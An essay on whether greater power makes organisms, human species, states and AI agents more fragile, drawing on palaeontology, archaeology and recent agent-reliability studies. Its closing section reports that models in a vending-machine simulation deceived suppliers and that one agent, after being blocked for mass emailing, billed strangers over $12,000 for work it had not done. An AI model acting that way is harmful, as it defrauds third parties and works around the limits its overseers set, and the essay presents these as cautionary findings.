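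The wild herds of the African grasslands had a similar effect. By grazing intensely and then moving on, they prevented the most efficient grasses from taking over. Powerful consumers can therefore protect response diversity by limiting whichever species would otherwise dominate. (The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij goes further and argues that powerful organisms build productive ecosystems.)

Paine's experiment also shows that a shore that depends on one predator is vulnerable to losing it. The effects of losing a top predator vary greatly between ecosystems. Heath, Speirs and colleagues (2013) found in *Understanding patterns and processes in models of trophic cascades* that simple models produced realistic effects only if crowding limited how much the consumers ate or how long they survived.

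An ecosystem depends less on any one consumer if several do the same job in different ways. Holling describes 35 species of insect-eating birds that help control the spruce budworm. Some eat a modest number of caterpillars whether the insects are common or rare, while others eat many but only when caterpillar numbers are within a narrow range. Together they control the budworm under a wider range of conditions than any one species could.

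Holling uses warm-blooded animals, which regulate their temperature in a similar way, as a counterexample to the idea that tight control must end in collapse. Birds and mammals use about ten times as much energy as cold-blooded animals and keep their bodies close to a lethal temperature. Data Holling collected suggest they can survive a range of about 20°C in internal temperature, compared with about 40°C for cold-blooded land animals. They have lost resilience to changes inside their bodies, but can stay active in a much wider range of weather. Five overlapping mechanisms, including sweating and producing extra heat, keep their temperature steady, so they do not rely on any single one. Their high energy use is still a weakness. A shrew, for example, starves long before a lizard does.

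## If powerful organisms are vulnerable to catastrophe, why has their power grown over time?

Most organisms that are powerful in Vermeij's sense, meaning they spend a lot of energy per unit of time, depend on a large and steady supply of food. If a catastrophe cuts off the supply, the animals that need the most should be among the first to starve. Yet the largest organisms have become vastly larger since life began, and their energy use has risen with their size.

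Powerful organisms can be vulnerable to catastrophe even as power grows over time, because the most powerful organisms of one age are rarely the ancestors of the most powerful organisms of the next. Catastrophes remove the dominant organisms, and the lineages that replace them usually have tens of millions of years to evolve before the next catastrophe.

### Why competition favors power

Vermeij (2019) argues in *Power, competition, and the nature of history* that power has risen in steps throughout the history of life, a case he extended in his 2023 book *The Evolution of Power*. His argument starts with competition for food, light and space, which are always scarce somewhere. The organisms that win tend to gain or spend more power than their rivals. Losers often survive, but many end up in places with less energy and fewer competitors. Others evolve faster escapes or stronger defences against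 powerful enemies, so power spreads through the ecosystem.

A new high-power way of life can succeed only where resources are abundant and predictable, and Vermeij argues that powerful organisms help to make them so. For example, burrowing clams make sediment more productive by bringing oxygen into it, and grazing animals often stimulate the growth of the plants they eat. A richer ecosystem can support even more powerful competitors. These gains accumulate because later innovations build on earlier ones.

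In UC Davis' *Geerat Vermeij Discusses New Book*, Vermeij links power to agency, saying that more powerful organisms are more able to modify their environment. The link is loose, since a tall tree has much power but can make few choices.

The theory doesn't require powerful lineages to last. Vermeij defines winning as gaining access to scarce resources, and applies the term to individuals and tightly coordinated groups. He says that winning does not refer to the fate of lineages, and that short-term competitive advantages often conflict with a lineage's long-term survival. He also doesn't think that losers with little power are necessarily vulnerable. In an interview on Big Biology's *How power explains the history of life*, he said that great power brings risk, because organisms that need plentiful resources die when those resources run out, while those that need less can survive.

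### How much the catastrophes took away

Vermeij uses the body mass of the largest land animals to estimate how far power fell in two mass extinctions:

| Extinction | Largest land animals before | Largest land animals after | Reduction in mass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End-Permian | 2,000 kg | 30 kg | About 67 times |
| End-Cretaceous | 15,000 kg | About 100 kg | About 150 times |

(He describes the first reduction as three orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold, but his figures give less than a hundredfold.) Power probably fell by less than mass did. In many groups of animals, energy use scales roughly as mass^(3/4), so power would have fallen by factors of about 23 and 43.

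A fall in maximum size does not by itself show that large animals were especially vulnerable. If a catastrophe killed 90% of species at random, there would be about a 35% chance that the ten largest all died. But for the maximum to fall from 2,000 kg to 30 kg, every species heavier than 30 kg has to disappear. If there were fifty such species, the chance of losing them all at random would be about 0.5%.

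*Gigantism and Its Implications for the History of Life* (Vermeij, 2016) states that large species suffered selectively in every major crisis. That claim is too sweeping, since the studies of marine genera described earlier found no consistent bias against large animals. The results may differ partly because those studies compared animals of all sizes, while Vermeij was interested only in the very largest.

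The losses were severe but temporary. Vermeij estimates that the reversals and recoveries together took up at most 15 to 20 million of the last 540 million years, or about 3 to 4%. Large animals were absent from land for 8 to 10 million years after the end-Permian extinction, but by the Middle Triassic there were plant-eaters and predators larger than those of the Permian. Schaal, Clapham and colleagues (2016) found in *Comparative Size Evolution Of Marine Clades* that the reduction in the size of marine organisms after the same extinction was limited to the first part of the Early Triassic.

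It takes about six doublings to make up a 67-fold loss and just over seven to make up a 150-fold one. If maximum size doubled every three million years, it would recover in about 18 million years from the smaller loss and 22 million from the larger. The five major mass extinctions were at least 51 million years apart, so giants had time to return and then exceed the old record.

### Roles and their occupants

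A role is a way of making a living in an ecosystem, such as hunting large animals on land. Its occupant is whichever lineage lives that way at the time. Vermeij's 2016 survey of giants shows how often the occupants changed. The table gives the largest known animal in five roles during each of the last three eras. The end-Permian extinction separates the first two eras, and the end-Cretaceous extinction separates the last two.

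| Role | Paleozoic | Mesozoic | Cenozoic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predator on the ground | *Anteosaurus*, an early relative of mammals (2,000 kg) | *Tyrannosaurus*, a dinosaur (7,700 kg) | *Arctotherium*, a bear (about 1,000–2,000 kg) |
| Plant-eater on land | *Tapinocephalus*, an early relative of mammals (1,600–2,000 kg) | *Argentinosaurus*, a dinosaur (90,000 kg) | *Indricotherium*, a relative of rhinos (15,000–20,000 kg) |
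| Flying predator | *Meganeuropsis*, an insect (71 cm wingspan) | *Quetzalcoatlus*, a pterosaur (10–11 m wingspan) | *Pelagornis*, a bird (6.4 m wingspan) |
| Predator in open water | *Helicoprion*, a relative of sharks (10 m) | *Shonisaurus*, a marine reptile (17–20 m) | Sperm whale (24 m) |
| Plankton-feeder in open water | *Titanichthys*, an armoured fish (2.5 m) | *Leedsichthys*, a bony fish (9 m) | Blue whale (33.5 m) |

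Each role had different occupants in each era. The clade that includes mammals and the two Permian land giants lost both giants' roles to dinosaurs, then regained them after the large dinosaurs died out. Some groups kept a role. The largest solitary animals living with photosynthetic partners were bivalves in all three eras, although the species changed.

A prediction that a role will be filled can therefore be right even if a prediction about which organisms will fill it is wrong. Someone in the late Cretaceous who expected giant plant-eaters to live on land fifty million years later would have been right, but wrong to expect them to be dinosaurs. Vermeij similarly said on Big Biology that he considers rising power predictable, but not when, where or in which lineage it will rise.

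The new occupants usually had useful abilities before the old ones disappeared. Vermeij cites an analysis of 23 major innovations that increased power over the last 400 million years. All of them arose well before or well after mass extinctions, and each evolved in more than one lineage. He suggests that these lineages began as opportunists, exploiting brief periods when resources were easy to get, and became lasting dominants only after a disruption removed powerful incumbents. Mammals fit this account, since they were probably warm-blooded long before the end-Cretaceous extinction but grew large only after it.

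The timing of the innovations is weaker evidence than it first appears. If crises and recoveries took up 20 million of those 400 million years, 23 innovations arising at random times would have about a 31% chance of missing them all. So the result is good evidence that mass extinctions are not the main source of innovations, but it does not show that they suppress innovation. (The average activity of sea-floor animals, which Clapham measured, rose during extinctions, but that can happen simply because less active animals die.)

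*Origin of the cell nucleus, mitosis and sex* supports a similar distinction between innovation and replacement. According to the paper, mass extinctions allowed one group of reptiles, molluscs or reef-building corals to replace another, but there is no reason to think that changes in the physical environment stimulated the most important innovations in the history of life.

### Would power have risen anyway?

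The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that a trend of this kind can arise even if large or complex organisms have no general advantage. Life began close to the minimum possible size, so as lineages varied, the range of sizes could expand only upwards. McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, calls this a passive trend and contrasts it with a driven trend, in which something such as natural selection pushes lineages in one direction throughout the range.

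Suppose 1,024 lineages start at the minimum size. In each interval, a lineage at the minimum is equally likely to double in size or stay the same, and any larger lineage is equally likely to double or halve. After ten intervals, we would expect about 252 lineages to be at the minimum, which would still be the most common size, but about one to be 1,024 times as large. The maximum and average sizes would both have risen, even though being larger gave no lineage an advantage.

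A passive trend can also recover from a catastrophe. If every lineage more than eight times the minimum size died out, the survivors would keep varying and some of their descendants would become large again. The return of giants after mass extinctions therefore doesn't show that competition favored them. Vermeij acknowledges that most lineages have little power and that the trend appears mainly at the upper extreme, as a passive trend would produce.

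He replies that competition and natural selection are universal, so a model without them applies to almost nothing. But competition could be universal without causing this trend. Selection might favor larger bodies in some lineages and smaller ones in others, and the overall result could look much like the random example.

A better test is to compare ancestors and descendants that are well above the minimum size. In a passive trend, a large species should be as likely to give rise to a smaller species as to a larger one. In *Cope's Rule and the Dynamics of Body Mass Evolution*, Alroy used 1,534 species of North American fossil mammals to compare newer species with older ones in the same genus. The newer species were on average 9.1% larger. The effect was close to zero for small mammals and stronger for large ones, so a lower limit on size could not have caused it.

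This is good evidence that the trend in mammals was at least partly driven. It does not show that competition was the cause, because a large body has other advantages, such as holding heat. The steady increase also could not explain a sudden jump in the maximum size of mammals at the end of the Cretaceous, which we would expect if mammals were taking over roles that dinosaurs had left vacant.

Replacement within a role can provide another test of whether the trend is passive, because a passive trend would add active forms without removing the slow ones. Vermeij points out that active cephalopods with an internal shell or none, such as squid, have almost completely replaced the slower ones that lived in external shells. However, this is one example in a theory about all of life, and McShea lists rising energy use among many proposed trends, of which researchers have documented only a few.

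The physical environment may also have influenced how fast power grew. Stanford University's *evolution body size* shows that the maximum size of organisms rose in distinct steps that roughly match increases in atmospheric oxygen. Vermeij accepts a correlation between oxygen and gigantism in the Paleozoic but finds none afterwards, perhaps because animals had evolved better ways of taking in oxygen.

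Land animals fit the theory less well, because the largest ones lived in the Mesozoic. Vermeij argues that social groups then took over from giant individuals, and that a coordinated group can act as one powerful unit. That is plausible, but it switches the measure of power from individuals to groups at the point where individual power stops rising. To test the theory fairly, researchers would have to estimate the power of social groups both during the Mesozoic and after it.

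### Dogs that succeeded as individuals

The fossil dogs of North America show how selection for individual success might harm a lineage. In CBS News' *Big Animals Prone To Extinction*, the palaeontologist Blaire Van Valkenburgh explained that a large predator benefits from being dominant at feeding time. But it also needs large prey, and its descendants tend to evolve teeth that are good for little except eating meat.

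Van Valkenburgh, Wang and Damuth (2004), in *Cope's Rule, Hypercarnivory, and Extinction in North American Canids*, studied two major extinct clades of dogs. In both, as large size evolved, diets shifted to mostly meat and species lasted for less time. They concluded that selection for traits that helped individual dogs had led to the failure of the clades.

The association was not statistically significant, as Balisi and colleagues point out in *Dietary specialization is linked to reduced species durations*, which later found shorter maximum durations among the most carnivorous canid species. *Iterative evolution of large-bodied hypercarnivory in canids benefits species but not clades* (Balisi and Van Valkenburgh, 2020) then tested extinction risk directly, comparing 32 large meat-specialists with 100 other canid species. Of the 17 points in time it examined, survivors and victims differed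 significantly in size and diet only at the end of the last ice age, about 11,000 years ago. For most of the family's history, large meat-specialists went extinct at much the same rate as other canids.

That is hard to reconcile with their shorter durations, since species that last half as long should die out twice as often. Balisi and Van Valkenburgh suggest that the comparison group may be part of the reason, because it included small dog species with teeth adapted to eating plants. Those species also tended not to last long, which could have raised the group's extinction rate.

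They conclude that being a large meat specialist was a liability for clades but not for species. One possible reason is that specialists rarely regain lost teeth, which leaves them fewer ways to evolve, so a clade of them may produce a narrower range of new species to replace those that die out. But the researchers found no significant correlation between size or diet and the rate at which new species appeared.

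Irreversible specialization can also make a harmless trait look fatal. Suppose a clade starts with only generalist lineages, 10% of the remaining generalists become large, meat-eating specialists every million years, and none ever change back. After 20 million years, about 88% of the lineages will be specialists. If the clade then dies out for an unrelated reason, most of its last members will still be specialists. Balisi and Van Valkenburgh acknowledge that the change in diet may not have ultimately caused the two clades' extinction.

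We know more about the order in which dog subfamilies replaced one another than about why the earlier ones died out. The first subfamily began as small animals with mixed diets and produced large meat-specialists about ten million years later. The last of them died out around 14.8 million years ago. Members of a second subfamily took over the role and disappeared about two million years ago. A third, which includes living wolves and foxes, then produced large hunters such as the dire wolf.

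Other predator families helped determine when the role of large meat-eater was open to dogs. By about 16 million years ago, the cat-like nimravids had disappeared from North America and the bear-dogs, another family of predators, were declining. True cats did not arrive until about 10 million years ago. Large meat-eating dogs were most diverse between 13 and 8 million years ago, partly within this gap. These dates are consistent with dogs taking over a role that cat-like predators had left, but Balisi and Van Valkenburgh caution that overlapping dates do not establish competition.

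A role can also stay partly empty for a long time. Late in the last ice age, some North American communities had as many as seven large specialist meat-eaters, including the dire wolf, the American lion and two sabre-toothed cats. Today they have at most two, the grey wolf and the mountain lion.

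## What does the history of humans and their societies show?

Modern humans are the obvious counterexample to the idea that greater agency makes a lineage fragile. They plan years ahead, rebuild their surroundings and live on every continent. But several other human species that also made tools and spread across continents are now extinct.

### Reasoning from one survivor

People can only ask why their species survived because it did, so its survival is weak evidence that it was likely to survive. The fate of related species is more informative. In *Past Extinctions of Homo Species Coincided with Increased Vulnerability to Climatic Change* (2020), Raia, Mondanaro and colleagues studied the six best-documented *Homo* species. They think two of the early species, *H. habilis* and *H. ergaster*, probably evolved into later ones instead of dying out. Three of the other four lineages ended: *H.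 erectus*, *H. heidelbergensis* and the Neanderthals.

Suppose each of the four lineages had an even chance of surviving to the present. Excluding cases where all four died out, since no one would be here to observe them, exactly one would survive about 27% of the time. If each had only a 10% chance, exactly one would survive about 85% of the time. A single survivor therefore favors the lower chance by about three to one. Four related lineages are a tiny sample, but they don't support the idea that human abilities made survival likely.

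*Homo sapiens* hasn't yet lasted very long, either. The oldest known fossils are about 315,000 years old, while *H. erectus* lasted for well over a million years. (Raup put the average for species in the fossil record at about four million.)

It is also unclear how much more agency the surviving species had. Brian Stewart, an archaeologist quoted in the University of Michigan's *Homo sapiens*, thinks most major cognitive advances had probably occurred by the time of our last common ancestor with Neanderthals, which he identifies as *H. heidelbergensis*. If he is right, *H. heidelbergensis* and the Neanderthals probably had these abilities too, though the older *H. erectus* may not have.

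### What happened to the other human species

Raia and colleagues expected human species to keep living in about the same range of climates throughout their existence, because fire, clothing and migration would protect them from change. To test this, they combined simulated climates with 2,754 age estimates from fossil and archaeological sites. They divided each species' history into periods and measured how much of its total climatic range it occupied in each.

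The range stayed fairly steady for most of each species' history. In the three lineages that ended, it narrowed suddenly in the last period.

| Species | Climates in its last period | Geographic range in its last period | Possible competition with *H. sapiens* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *H. erectus* | Narrow, and unusual for the species | Small, but it had already shrunk earlier | Unlikely: its last known site, in Java, is some 50,000 years older than the arrival of *H. sapiens* there |
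| *H. heidelbergensis* | Narrow, and unusual for the species | Larger than ever | Unlikely: its youngest sites are at least 50,000 years older than the first *H. sapiens* outside Africa |
| Neanderthals | Narrow, but not unusual for the species | No significant reduction | Likely |

A species dying out for any reason might leave its last remains in only a few climates, so Raia and colleagues also compared the climates each species had used in its second-to-last period with those it faced in its last. The three extinct species were more vulnerable to the change than *H. sapiens* was. When the researchers held the climate constant, the extinct species' vulnerability fell.

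This is reasonable evidence that climate contributed to the extinctions, especially where no rival was nearby. But the record for *H. erectus* contains only 61 usable occurrences, and its last period is on the order of 100,000 years long, too coarse to show what killed the species. For Neanderthals, the analysis cannot fully separate the effects of climate and competition. Both died out despite being among the most technologically advanced animals that had ever lived.

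### Why did *Homo sapiens* survive?

In *Defining the 'generalist specialist' niche for Pleistocene Homo sapiens*, Roberts and Stewart (2018) reviewed the archaeological evidence and argued that *Homo sapiens* was unusually flexible ecologically. They called it a "generalist specialist", a species that lives in many environments because its populations specialize in different ones. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *Homo Sapiens Developed a New Ecological Niche* gives the examples of foragers in mountain rainforests and mammoth hunters in the Arctic.

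This resembles the protection that Knope found in varied groups of marine animals, whose members did not all face the same risks. But human populations can also exchange techniques and people, which different marine species cannot do. Stewart suggests that food sharing between unrelated people, long-distance exchange and ritual ties helped populations live in so many places.

Their review did not test the idea statistically. Recent sites are more likely to survive, so a species can seem to occupy more habitats over time just because archaeologists find more of its later camps. Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025) allowed for this in *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*. They matched 479 dated layers from African sites, between 120,000 and 14,000 years old, to simulated climate and vegetation. Then they drew 100 random samples in which older and younger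 periods had similar numbers of sites.

For each sample, they compared two models. In one, people always preferred the same conditions, so their range changed only when the climate did. In the other, their preferences could change. The second model was clearly better in 91 of the 100 samples, and in 95 when they used a different climate simulation. From about 70,000 years ago, people increasingly used forests and deserts. The expansion peaked about 50,000 years ago, when the ancestors of today's non-African populations were leaving the continent.

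Earlier groups of *H. sapiens* had also left Africa, but people outside it today carry no detectable ancestry from them. According to the University of Cambridge, these groups seem to have left when unusual rainfall opened "green corridors" through the deserts. They were the same species as the later migrants but did not last, so modern human anatomy was not enough and something else probably changed.

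Hallett and colleagues do not know what it was, and there are several rival explanations:

- **Technology or cognition.** New weapons or symbolic communication might have opened new habitats, but both appear in Africa well before the successful dispersal, and no single invention spread widely at the right time.
- **Social networks.** Andrea Manica, one of the researchers, told The New York Times (2025) that the important change was "a more connected species", in which people and ideas moved further.
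- **Ideas from elsewhere in Africa.** *A dispersal of Homo sapiens from southern to eastern Africa* uses mitochondrial DNA to argue that migrants may have brought important cultural traits north just before the dispersal.
- **Immunity.** Interbreeding with other human species might have given migrants useful resistance to disease. The Max Planck Society's *Before dispersing out of Africa, humans learned to thrive in diverse habitats* objects that earlier interbreeding does not seem to have saved earlier migrants.
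- **Population size.** Larger numbers could have pushed people into harder habitats and helped them replace other humans. *The shaping of human diversity* offers population growth combined with harsh climate as a working hypothesis for the end of archaic humans in Africa.

Chance could also have left only one human species. Suppose two equally capable species occupy the same region, and whenever a band dies out, a new band descended from a randomly chosen band of either species replaces it. Eventually only one species will remain, and each species' chance of surviving equals its starting share of the bands. A species that starts with 90% of the bands survives nine times out of ten, even with no advantage in ability. Random replacement can't explain the loss of *H. erectus* in Java before *H. sapiens* arrived, but it could have contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance.

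These explanations overlap, since larger populations support wider networks and better techniques can feed more people. Most of them involve agency, but largely the agency of connected groups. Because the successful dispersal happened only once, its timing cannot show which cause was decisive.

### Do states become more fragile with age?

Societies give researchers many more cases to compare. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) used survival analysis, a method from medicine and engineering, to test whether premodern states became more likely to end as they aged. The study drew on two databases, one with 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800 and another with 291, according to Luke Kemp, one of the researchers, in *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (Bangladesh Post, 2025).

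If states did not age, a 200-year-old state would be no more likely to end in the next year than a 20-year-old one. At a constant risk of 0.5% a year, for example, about 39% of states would end in their first century, and about 39% of the survivors would end in their second. If the risk rose to 1% a year after the first century, about 63% of the survivors would end in the second.

In both databases, the risk rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. In humans, by comparison, the risk of dying doubles every six or seven years. The pattern remained when the researchers excluded dynasties, which often end because of succession disputes. An earlier study of 42 empires found no effect of age, but it was much smaller.

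The meaning of the result depends on what counts as the end of a state. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) defines it as a significant change in the state's form, function or sovereignty. That can be the collapse of a whole society, but also a coup or Rome's change from a republic to an empire. The date of a state's end is often disputed too. The Byzantine Empire could be said to have ended in 1204, when crusaders sacked Constantinople, or in 1453, when the city fell to the Ottomans. The researchers used both early and late estimates.

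Kemp's selection of states may also make young ones look too safe. The dataset includes only states whose institutions worked without relying on a ruler's charisma, which probably excludes many that fell apart when their founder died. This would mainly affect the first few decades, so it is unlikely to explain a rise in risk lasting two centuries. The later plateau could partly be a sorting effect, because if fragile states end early, the average risk among the remaining ones can level off even while each of them continues to age.

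Other evidence suggests that some societies did lose resilience. Kemp reports that populations of Europe's first farmers and of the Pueblo societies in what is now the south-western United States recovered more slowly from shocks such as droughts shortly before they collapsed. Systems often recover more slowly as they near a tipping point.

Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that extract wealth as possible causes. Some of these resemble the loss of resilience in the adaptive cycle. But they measured the age of states, not their power or skill at solving problems, and an old state may be weak. The study therefore supports the claim that states accumulate weaknesses, but it doesn't show that the most capable states were the most fragile.

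### Do repeated setbacks make populations tougher?

Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) reached a more encouraging conclusion in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*. They studied 154 population downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years, using the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough guide to population. A downturn was a period when this number fell significantly below the level expected from long-term growth. The median downturn lasted 98 years.

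They scored each downturn in two ways. If b is the level at the start, x the lowest level and e the level at the end, then

resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (|b| + |b − x|)

recovery = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

Suppose activity falls from 100 to 60 and is back to 90 by the end. Resistance is 1 − 80/140, or about 0.43, and recovery is 80/50 − 1 = 0.6. Both scores would be 1 if there were no loss or a full recovery, respectively. (Riris and colleagues call the second score "resilience", but it does not measure how large a shock the population could absorb.)

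Populations with more frequent downturns resisted them better and recovered more fully. The frequency of downturns accounted for about 46% of the variation in resistance and 29% of the variation in recovery. Farming and herding societies had downturns more often than some other societies, so producing food may have exposed people to more setbacks and given them more practice in handling them. Riris and colleagues speculate that people learned more about their land during downturns and passed on the practices that worked.

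But the measure of frequency may exaggerate the effect. For each downturn, the researchers divided the number of downturns the region had experienced so far by the length of that downturn. A region's fourth downturn would score 80 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but only 8 if it lasted 500. Short downturns automatically count as more frequent, and they may also be shallower because the population has less time to fall. This could produce some of the association even if people learned nothing.

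Survivorship bias is another possible problem. A population that disappears in its first downturn has no later ones, so later downturns happen only to populations tough enough to survive the earlier ones. The result suggests but does not establish that hardship makes a given population stronger.

Surviving past shocks does not guarantee surviving later ones. The Maya survived five earlier droughts and continued to grow before their civilization declined, according to an article on the website Resilience. Riris and colleagues also cite the Norse settlers of Greenland, who relied increasingly on seafood to protect themselves from crop failures. This worked in the short term but left them more vulnerable to long-term cooling.

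### How societies differ from species

Societies can prepare for events that natural selection cannot anticipate. People can learn from written records about a flood that no living person has seen, or about a mistake that killed everyone who made it. They can also store food. If each year's harvest has an independent 10% chance of failing, people with no reserve have the same chance of running out of food that year. A full year's reserve cuts this to about 1%, because they run out only if two harvests in a row fail. But if half of all failures are followed by another the next year, as in a long drought, the risk falls only to about 5%.

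The end of a state is also much less final than the extinction of a species. Kemp notes that many communities survived and even prospered after a full collapse, and that some fallen states had been highly unequal and predatory. The people usually keep their language and skills, and can build new institutions or adopt a neighbour's. Tim Lenton, one of Scheffer's colleagues, told the University of Exeter that some societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but only by reinventing themselves. States can therefore fall often while their people survive.

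### Shocks of their own making

The same abilities that protect people from old dangers can create new ones, including nuclear war and rapid climate change. Kemp argues that a few powerful states and state-backed corporations produce most global risks. Close connections between societies help them share food and knowledge, but can also spread pandemics and financial crises. Other species are also at risk, as the loss of large mammals during human expansion suggests.

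Greater capability lowers the total risk only if it removes more danger than it adds. A species with an expected lifespan of four million years has about a one-in-four-million chance of extinction in any year. If technology removed that risk entirely but added a one-in-a-million yearly chance that people would destroy themselves, the total yearly risk would be four times as high.

Humanity's record is a poor guide to the size of these new risks. About 300,000 years of survival suggest that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is low, but nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years. Even if they carried a 1% chance of ending civilization each year, civilization would still have about a 45% chance of surviving 80 years.

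## Do more capable AI agents cope better when conditions change?

Researchers can expose an AI agent to the same disruption as often as they like, whereas they can't rerun the end-Cretaceous extinction. Most current agents use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, to decide what to do next. AI companies release stronger models every few months, so researchers can also test whether more capable agents are more robust.

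More capable agents cope better in several respects. Recent agents keep working when their tools fail, break fewer rules and often earn more in simulated businesses. But they are not much more consistent than older ones, stronger models tend to make the same mistakes as one another more often, and groups of agents can fail at work that one agent handles well.

### Four things to measure

An agent that copes well could be good at any of four things:

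- **Average success:** the share of tasks it completes in normal conditions.
- **Consistency:** whether it gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- **Performance in unfamiliar conditions:** how much of its success it keeps when the task or its surroundings change.
- **Recovery:** how often it gets back on course after an error, whether its own or someone else's.

Agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in consistency. One agent might always complete the same 60% of its tasks and fail the rest, while another has a 60% chance of completing any task. If each attempts every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 60% of tasks, and the second on about 8%. People can learn which jobs to give the first agent, but they have to check everything the second one does.

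Long tasks magnify small error rates. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, the steps are independent and any error ruins the task, it completes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time, since 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. Error correction changes this a great deal:

| Share of errors the agent catches and fixes | Reliability per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
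| None | 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 98% | 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

The table assumes that fixing one error never causes another and that the agent can undo its mistakes. An agent that notices it has paid the wrong supplier may not be able to get the money back. Errors may also cluster in a few tasks. An agent that got every step right on 95% of tasks and every step wrong on the rest would have the same 95% reliability per step, but it would complete 95% of its tasks, however long they were.

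### Has reliability risen with capability?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 research questions from GAIA, a test that requires web browsing and file handling, and on 26 simulated airline customer service requests. They attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed details such as date formats, and made tools fail at random with 20% probability.

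| Measure | Result as models became more capable |
| --- | --- |
| Average success | Rose steadily on both sets of tasks |
| Consistency | Improved little, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Most models lost little when formats changed, but some lost a lot when the instructions were worded differently |
| Recovery | Most models lost little when tools failed |

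The overall reliability score, which leaves out average success, rose only slightly over 24 months. The gains were moderate in customer service and very small on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended.

The recovery result favors capable agents, but it is hard to say how much capability contributed. Most of the models scored close to the maximum, so there was little room to measure improvement. The score is also a ratio of success with faults to success without them. An agent that falls from 90% to 81% gets the same score as one that falls from 50% to 45%, although the first still completes far more tasks. Finally, the faults came from outside the agents. An agent's own mistakes are harder to recover from in one respect, because no error message accompanies them.

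An agent needs to recognise when it has probably failed in order to catch its own errors. Newer models are better at estimating their overall success rate. They have also become somewhat better at identifying which customer service tasks they got wrong, but on the GAIA benchmark this ability has stagnated or declined.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models are less consistent because they have more ways to solve a problem and don't always use the same one. This variety could help an agent that meets an obstacle. It is a problem mainly when someone needs the same result every time.

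Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs a measure separate from capability, because two agents that each fail 20% of the time can fail in very different ways. They accept that an agent that never fails would need no such measure. Their evidence is limited to two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each, and they used other AI models to judge rule-breaking. The newest models did clearly better than older ones on the rule-breaking measure.

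### Running a business

Small errors have time to add up in longer tests. Early examples include GovSim (2024), in which groups of agents shared a limited resource, and the original Vending-Bench (2025), in which an agent ran a simulated vending machine. In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent tries to make as much money as it can in one simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, it added hostile suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

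OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance on the September 2026 leaderboard, at $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, about 50% more than the $9,619 that GPT-5.6 Sol made. Anthropic's models show no such trend. Claude Opus 4.7 made $10,937, Opus 5 made $11,182 and the newer Opus 5.5 made $9,235, though differences of this size could be due to chance. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times the best model's balance.

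These balances combine all four measures, so a model that bargains well could lose heavily whenever a delivery fails and still finish ahead of a model that recovers better. To measure recovery alone, researchers would have to run the same year with and without the failed deliveries. Some of the money also came from deceiving suppliers, which all three newly tested models did. Real suppliers might stop dealing with a customer that deceives them.

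Agents have done much worse with real businesses. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three of the strongest models each started five companies with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 had lost money by the end of that time. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with no sales and an average loss of $89 per business. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203 per business. Astra had concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable, which Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's Chinese report on the test, *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026).

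Like an animal with low energy needs, an agent that spends little can outlast a more active one when there is little to earn. But 77 hours is very little time to build a business, and few people would have made a profit either, so the test provides little evidence of what these agents could do in a year.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar trial in which seven models had $300 and 72 hours each, and none earned anything. Most of the agents were paused for more than half the time. One of them, Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that the providers blocked it, so it switched to sending invoices and billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. The agent had recovered from a setback in the narrow sense that it found another way to pursue its goal, but it would be undesirable for agents to get better at this kind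 of recovery.

### Do stronger models make the same mistakes?

Using several models protects against errors only if they fail on different tasks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong:

| Collection of results | Models | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
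| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. In the regression for Helm, two models from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 52% of the questions they both miss if both are one standard deviation below average in accuracy, and to about 74% if both are one standard deviation above.

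Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA, which compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both would pick the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so we would expect them to agree 65.3% of the time. If they actually agree 80% of the time, CAPA is 0.147 / 0.347, or about 0.42. Zero would mean no more agreement than chance. (The full measure also takes into account how much probability each model gives to every option.)

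Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. This doesn't seem to be because strong models failed only on hard questions, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder ones.

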